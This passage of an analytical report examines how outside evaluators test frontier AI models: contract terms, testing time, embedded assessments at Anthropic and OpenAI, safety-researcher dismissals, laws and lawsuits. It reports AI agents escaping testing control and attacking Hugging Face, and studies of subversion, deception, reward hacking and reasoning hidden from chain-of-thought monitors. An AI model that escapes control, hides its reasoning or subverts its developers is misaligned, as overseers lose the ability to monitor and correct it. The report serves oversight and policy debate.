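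Confidentiality under that excerpt ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A developer can replace a model several times in that period.

OpenAI has good reasons for some of these terms. Competitors could learn from an unreleased model's outputs, and attackers could learn from a description of a jailbreak that still works. Checking a draft can also catch testers' mistakes. OpenAI says it uses non-disclosure agreements so that it can share confidential material, and a tester who refused to sign would see less of it.

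These are reasons to delay some findings and to cut details from others. They are much weaker reasons to give the developer a right to approve the whole report, because a developer that disagrees with an evaluator can publish a reply, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its sabotage report in 2025.

Keeping the terms themselves secret also seems hard to justify. If a tester's report leaves out a topic, readers want to know whether the tester found nothing, never looked, or had agreed not to discuss it. A tester who isn't allowed to describe the contract can't tell them which. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts, though it chose which ones.

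OpenAI also controls access. By default it gives testers models that it intends to release. It grants more access when it considers this necessary for a safety question, for instance to a version that answers any request. That version would be dangerous if misused, so OpenAI requires strict security for it. A tester who has only the release version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and so report that the model is harmless when only its safeguards prevent harm.

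### Payment and the next invitation

OpenAI offers to pay all of its third-party assessors, either in money or by covering their use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. OpenAI says it pays because the field needs stable funding, which is fair, since careful testing is expensive and few other customers would pay for it.

This removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but a tester who brings bad news could still lose the next invitation. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products that would otherwise cost it a lot in computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR takes no other payment from AI companies. An evaluator that turns down money can therefore still depend on developers for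 access and free computing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Personal ties complicate this further. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and people on one of its evaluation projects had close relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether, because the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met.

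None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding. The closest to direct evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, which investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. According to Reuters, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI did not need to threaten them for them to take its future cooperation into account. They stood by their findings and said that their edits in response to OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

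### Testing time and the AEF-1 standard

The best-documented case of compressed testing time is SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before its public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days, or six days counting the weekend.

SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators that adopt the standard answer questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest. SecureBio noted that, according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five and provided four.

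Four days is enough to run a prepared set of questions, but probably not to learn how to draw out a new model's full abilities, follow up a strange answer, or check whether the developer's fix works. Short tests are therefore more likely to miss a problem than to report one that doesn't exist, so a clean result is less reassuring than it looks. If testers report a serious problem two days before a launch, the developer has to choose between delaying and releasing the model with a known flaw.

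Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power and said they "can almost dictate terms". This is thin evidence for a whole industry, since it consists of one measured case and the estimates of people who would like evaluators to have more power. But developers could easily rebut it by publishing the date each tester got access.

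A developer may not fully control how much time outside testers get, because the version it means to release might be ready only days before the launch, but it does control the launch date. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is right, the launch schedule put time pressure on employees' tests as well as outsiders'.

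Evaluators can cite AEF-1 as a common benchmark in negotiations, and readers can use it to discount a result obtained in four days, but it can't make a developer wait 20 days.

### The September pledges and the talks that followed

Embedded evaluators might avoid some of these problems. They work inside the company, so they don't have to wait until shortly before launch to get a copy of the model, and they can examine training while it is under way.

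In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence". If the companies kept these promises, evaluators would have far more freedom than under the terms in the 2025 excerpts.

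Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work included testing models, attacking them and assessing whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

The choice raised a question about independence. NPR reported that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and that the companies didn't address the potential conflict in their press releases. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that test depends partly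 on how much it earns from helping its clients use Anthropic's products. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people trust what they report.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that same September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Independent control of findings conflicts with a clause that requires the developer's written approval.

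Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

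The fear about rivals is reasonable, since the few organisations that can do this work tend to work for several competitors. But both remedies have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator that can work at only one company at a time has more to lose by offending it.

The sources were anonymous and both companies disputed parts of the account, but the companies' replies confirm much of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. That practice would be an improvement on the requirement for written approval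 in its 2025 excerpts. By 8 October, Anthropic had also softened its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

A week later Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

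Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period makes sense for an evaluator that is new to confidential work, but it also means the evaluator writes its first report knowing that the company will read it before deciding whether to offer better terms.

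Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to make it accountable for decisions based on evidence it can't publish, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 already followed this arrangement. Companies approved the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control.

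METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how well that division works in practice. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

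METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Because of the redactions, outside readers can't check how METR chose among those interpretations. In its earlier review of Anthropic's employee survey, METR could show that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. If Anthropic had redacted the survey answers, METR might have been able to say only that it found the survey unconvincing, and Anthropic could have simply disagreed.

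Yet the assessment caused concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation in response, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A trusted evaluator's conclusion can apparently influence public debate even when the public hasn't seen most of the evidence behind it. This reaction doesn't show whether the assessment changed anything Anthropic did.

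The exclusion of model architecture may be more serious than it sounds, because an evaluator who doesn't know the architecture may not know how much of the model's reasoning is visible. Monitoring a model's chain of thought only works if the model writes its reasoning down. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that AI company workers had discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture is the high risk of a leak, and it is among the things a competitor would most like to know.

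### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its own programme, which it linked to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. It had signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which had tested its models before; Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

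Apollo's assessment concerns *subversion*, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reprints much of the companies' announcements.

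METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce will study OpenAI's tests rather than the models themselves, to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training and help fix problems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of them.

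The table compares the terms given in these announcements and the press reports discussed below. A dash means that none of these sources specifies the term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| **Scope** | Whether models subvert their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
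| **Access** | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Staff contact** | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
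| **Pay** | — | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| **Redaction** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | — |
| **Route of appeal** | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

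Goodfire's arrangement is the least independent of the four, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. According to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The arrangement may still have the most direct influence on the models, since Goodfire's findings go straight to the people training them while changes are still possible. The public will find it harder to judge what resulted from those findings.

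Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its conditions in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions and a ban on publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

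That ban is a large restriction because Transluce will test at least one internal-only model and could not tell the public about a serious problem it found there. However, the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can raise disputes with it directly. Findings will therefore at least reach people with authority over the company, but Transluce's list of terms doesn't oblige the committee to answer, and any appeal stays within OpenAI.

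OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It could be more informative because OpenAI plans to show Transluce how test results inform its decisions to release models, a step that no published account has shown outsiders clearly.

### The right to say what the developer refused

Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions. METR has a comparable right at Anthropic, where it could disclose that the company had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Developers can still refuse requests under these terms, but it is harder for them to do so unnoticed than it was under contracts that treated their own terms as confidential.

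Apollo has a more complicated version, under which it cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records and publish what it found. If it couldn't see those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

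The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, and publishing an offhand remark as a fact about the company would be unfair. But a reader who learned that OpenAI had refused to confirm something could not tell whether it was a trivial rumour or a major failure.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Many safety researchers answered that it is not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

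In 2025 Anthropic corrected a wrong answer about its training only after the evaluator METR asked for details. An evaluator who talks only to people the company has selected, about questions agreed in advance, is less likely to find this kind of mistake.

OpenAI restricts contact between Apollo and its staff in both directions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can meet. According to NPR, if anyone else at OpenAI approaches an assessor, the assessor must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore could not quietly point out a problem to an assessor.

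The narrow scope of the assessments may be a bigger limitation. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The newsletter also quotes Nathan Calvin, who called METR's agreement extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

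Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and set different terms for each of them. It also quoted METR's view that people running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

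Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. She said these were chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the access would help assessors find failures OpenAI had not anticipated.

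OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of the pilots, which give evaluators more than the usual few days with a nearly finished model. METR's access to a training run, for example, could reveal a problem before OpenAI has a product to launch. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised something else. He didn't limit his promise to the claims OpenAI considers most relevant, and an evaluator with employee-like access could discover that OpenAI had chosen the wrong ones.

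### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026, CBS News reported that OpenAI had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three employees who worked on safety and who, the company said, had mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

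OpenAI said an internal investigation confirmed that the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a further statement from 9 October, in which the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI didn't specify what the information was.

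The Wall Street Journal described the events behind this in more detail. On 1 September The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company began to investigate a leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI fired them a week later.

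All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, so talking to METR was part of his job. He says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked companies not to adopt designs that would prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

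Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers might have kept every secret and still broken a rule about which channels to use. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in tracing a leak, and disappearing messages make it hard for anyone to show what they did or didn't share. But OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information, which is more serious than using the wrong app, and it has published no evidence that would let outsiders assess the charge.

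Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the dismissals probably had some such effect, because an employee deciding whether to mention something awkward to METR now knows that OpenAI dismissed a member of its METR team partly over how he had communicated. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help a company that wants its employees to cooperate.

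In a letter dated 29 October, House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

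OpenAI announced its embedded assessments three days after that deadline, and the dismissed researchers criticised them as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argued that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

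## What the law requires, permits and prevents

Altman's promise of employee-like access left evaluators negotiating over what it meant, with no obvious way to hold him to it. A law could strengthen their position by requiring developers to give outsiders access, requiring developers to respond to outsiders' findings, or giving someone the power to stop a release because of those findings. By November 2026, several laws mentioned outside evaluators and a few required them. Of the laws discussed here, only European Union law linked evaluators' findings to a government's power to take a model off the market.

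### Duties to let outsiders in

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It does not require them to use outsiders. A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators.

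Signatories agree to have their models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by their own staff. The code makes two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests for a "similarly safe or safer model", which roughly means one that poses no more of a particular risk than a model that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

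The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, though the developer itself decides whether the models are similar. The exception for failed searches is more worrying, because a developer may fail to find anyone qualified if it offers poor terms.

The code also comes fairly close to requiring developers to respond to outside input. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. It must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outside input informed the decision. The AI Office can therefore ask directly whether outside input had any influence, but the code doesn't require developers to give this account to the evaluators or the public.

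Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Evaluators can't order these measures themselves, and the Commission doesn't have to act on their results, even alarming ones.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they approach "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no such evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

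California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared two of OpenAI's documents. In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI provides for outside evaluations and for outsiders to stress-test safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". If the campaign has read both correctly, OpenAI has committed to less in the document that California can enforce.

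New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. The ban could have given outside findings legal weight, because a developer that had received a serious warning would have struggled to argue that the risk was reasonable.

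*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer American laws. Illinois' SB 315, enacted in July 2026, imposes the firmest duty among them. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo annual third-party audits covering "catastrophic risk assessments". But a yearly audit may not coincide with a release decision. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about five months apart, so an annual audit could have taken place after both launches.

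California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official recognition as evaluators if they can show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". It doesn't require any developer to hire a recognised evaluator. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to admit embedded evaluators before he signed, so the accord may have added only some pressure to keep that promise.

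The table lists answers to the three questions for each text, including the OpenAI agreements discussed next. A dash means the accounts cited here do not specify an answer.

| | Must outsiders be let in? | Must the developer answer them? | Can anyone stop a release on their findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code and AI Act** | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Partly, in a report to the AI Office | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
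| **California SB 53** | No, but developers must disclose how far evaluators were involved | No | No |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No; they recognise evaluators and register auditors | — | — |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, every year from 2028 | — | — |
| **New York RAISE Act** | No | No | No, after the amendments |
| **White House Accord** | Signatories agreed to an external auditor | — | Nobody can enforce it in law |
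| **OpenAI's restructuring agreements** | — | — | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations", which produced concessions meant to make the company prioritise safety.

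Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two states' agreements. In its view, the most important is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not what a delay would cost shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release.

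The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had also held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence of a significant change than most system cards offer, because Kolter was describing actual delays. But the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted, so it can't tell whether an outside evaluator's finding prompted either request.

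The committee's independence is also in doubt. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's power also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", which OpenAI hasn't publicly explained.

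Experts disagreed from the start about how much the arrangement would matter. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, who thought the arrangement gave the committee a "pretty active role". Other experts and advocates told CalMatters that there were numerous ways the for-profit company could still end up in charge.

Under Transluce's contract, the committee will receive the evaluator's full report. Outside evaluators without such a term may have to rely on OpenAI's staff to pass their findings on.

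Critics who think OpenAI has broken the agreements can complain to the attorneys general. Economic Security Project published one such appeal, in which a coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to its commitments provided independent oversight.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its embedded assessments. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out.

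The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it controlled and monitored these tests while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

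California could win its suit without showing that OpenAI had broken any of the concessions in its 2025 restructuring agreements. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance. In the complaint's introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies but doesn't mention the agreements. However, it is also suing the Foundation, which was supposed to provide the oversight.

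Bonta is asking a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter much more than the penalties, unless the court counted a very large number of violations. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri listed the steps the company had taken since the attack, including strengthening safeguards and publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". Outside investigations can evidently help a developer defend itself in public, whether or not they changed its decisions.

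The dispute over documents also shows how hard it can be to get information from an unwilling developer, even with subpoena power, which private evaluators lack. The state says OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

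### Researchers without an invitation

A researcher with an ordinary account can find serious flaws too, but has little protection. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A company can close the researcher's account without going to court. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it would reproduce recognisable film scenes and characters.

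The legal risks are harder to judge. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and the following year the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It's also unclear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

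Copyright law is another worry because it restricts bypassing the technical barriers that protect software. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption for studies of AI trustworthiness. The Office declined in 2024, partly on the grounds that the obstacles they described came from companies' control over their own platforms. That seems right for problems like Southen's, since an exemption would not have restored his account.

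*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and promise to protect those researchers' accounts. Developers could protect accounts by, for example, letting universities vet researchers in advance or offering an independent appeal after a suspension.

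Attackers could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. Vetting researchers in advance would help, and the safe harbour need not cover anyone who steals users' data or exploits a flaw. But a company's automated systems may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker during a test. Some good researchers would probably still lose their accounts, so a quick appeal seems essential.

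Protecting researchers' accounts may matter more than promising not to sue them, because a researcher who loses access to a model can't repeat a test on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access they needed never achieved more than partial independence.

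Finding a flaw is also of limited use if nobody at the company has to deal with it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a fuller reporting system, with a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than traditional security bugs, and a central body to pass on flaws that affect several developers. The central body would be useful because a jailbreak for one company's model may also work on another's, and the finder may warn only one company.

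Developers had granted parts of the proposed safe harbour by 2026. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, according to the researchers who wrote it. Bug bounties pay people to report flaws, but can impose tight restrictions. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 accepted only vetted applicants and put their prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

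Signatories to the EU code make a stronger promise. They must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and agree not to retaliate against them with legal action or technical measures. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or create serious danger. A developer generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, whereas OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication. But the developer decides which applicants meet its criteria for access, and someone who starts testing from an ordinary account without applying may get no protection from the code.

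### Independent verification organisations

A government could also license evaluators and require developers to use them. Supporters call these evaluators *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). An IVO would check whether an AI system meets safety criteria and report its findings, favourable or not.

The main argument for IVOs is that evaluators would no longer need an invitation from developers. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. With a legal mandate, a developer that disliked one evaluator's findings might be able to switch to another, but it could not stop outside evaluation. SB 813 creates the licence but not the mandate, so it leaves this problem mostly unsolved. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months.

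The main argument against independent verification organisations (IVOs) is that developers could capture them. If developers choose and pay their own IVOs, an organisation that reports serious problems may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The incentive to be lenient grows if the verdict is valuable to the developer. An early version of SB 813 would have made a favourable certificate very valuable by giving certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits.

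Good experimental evidence for this worry comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution.

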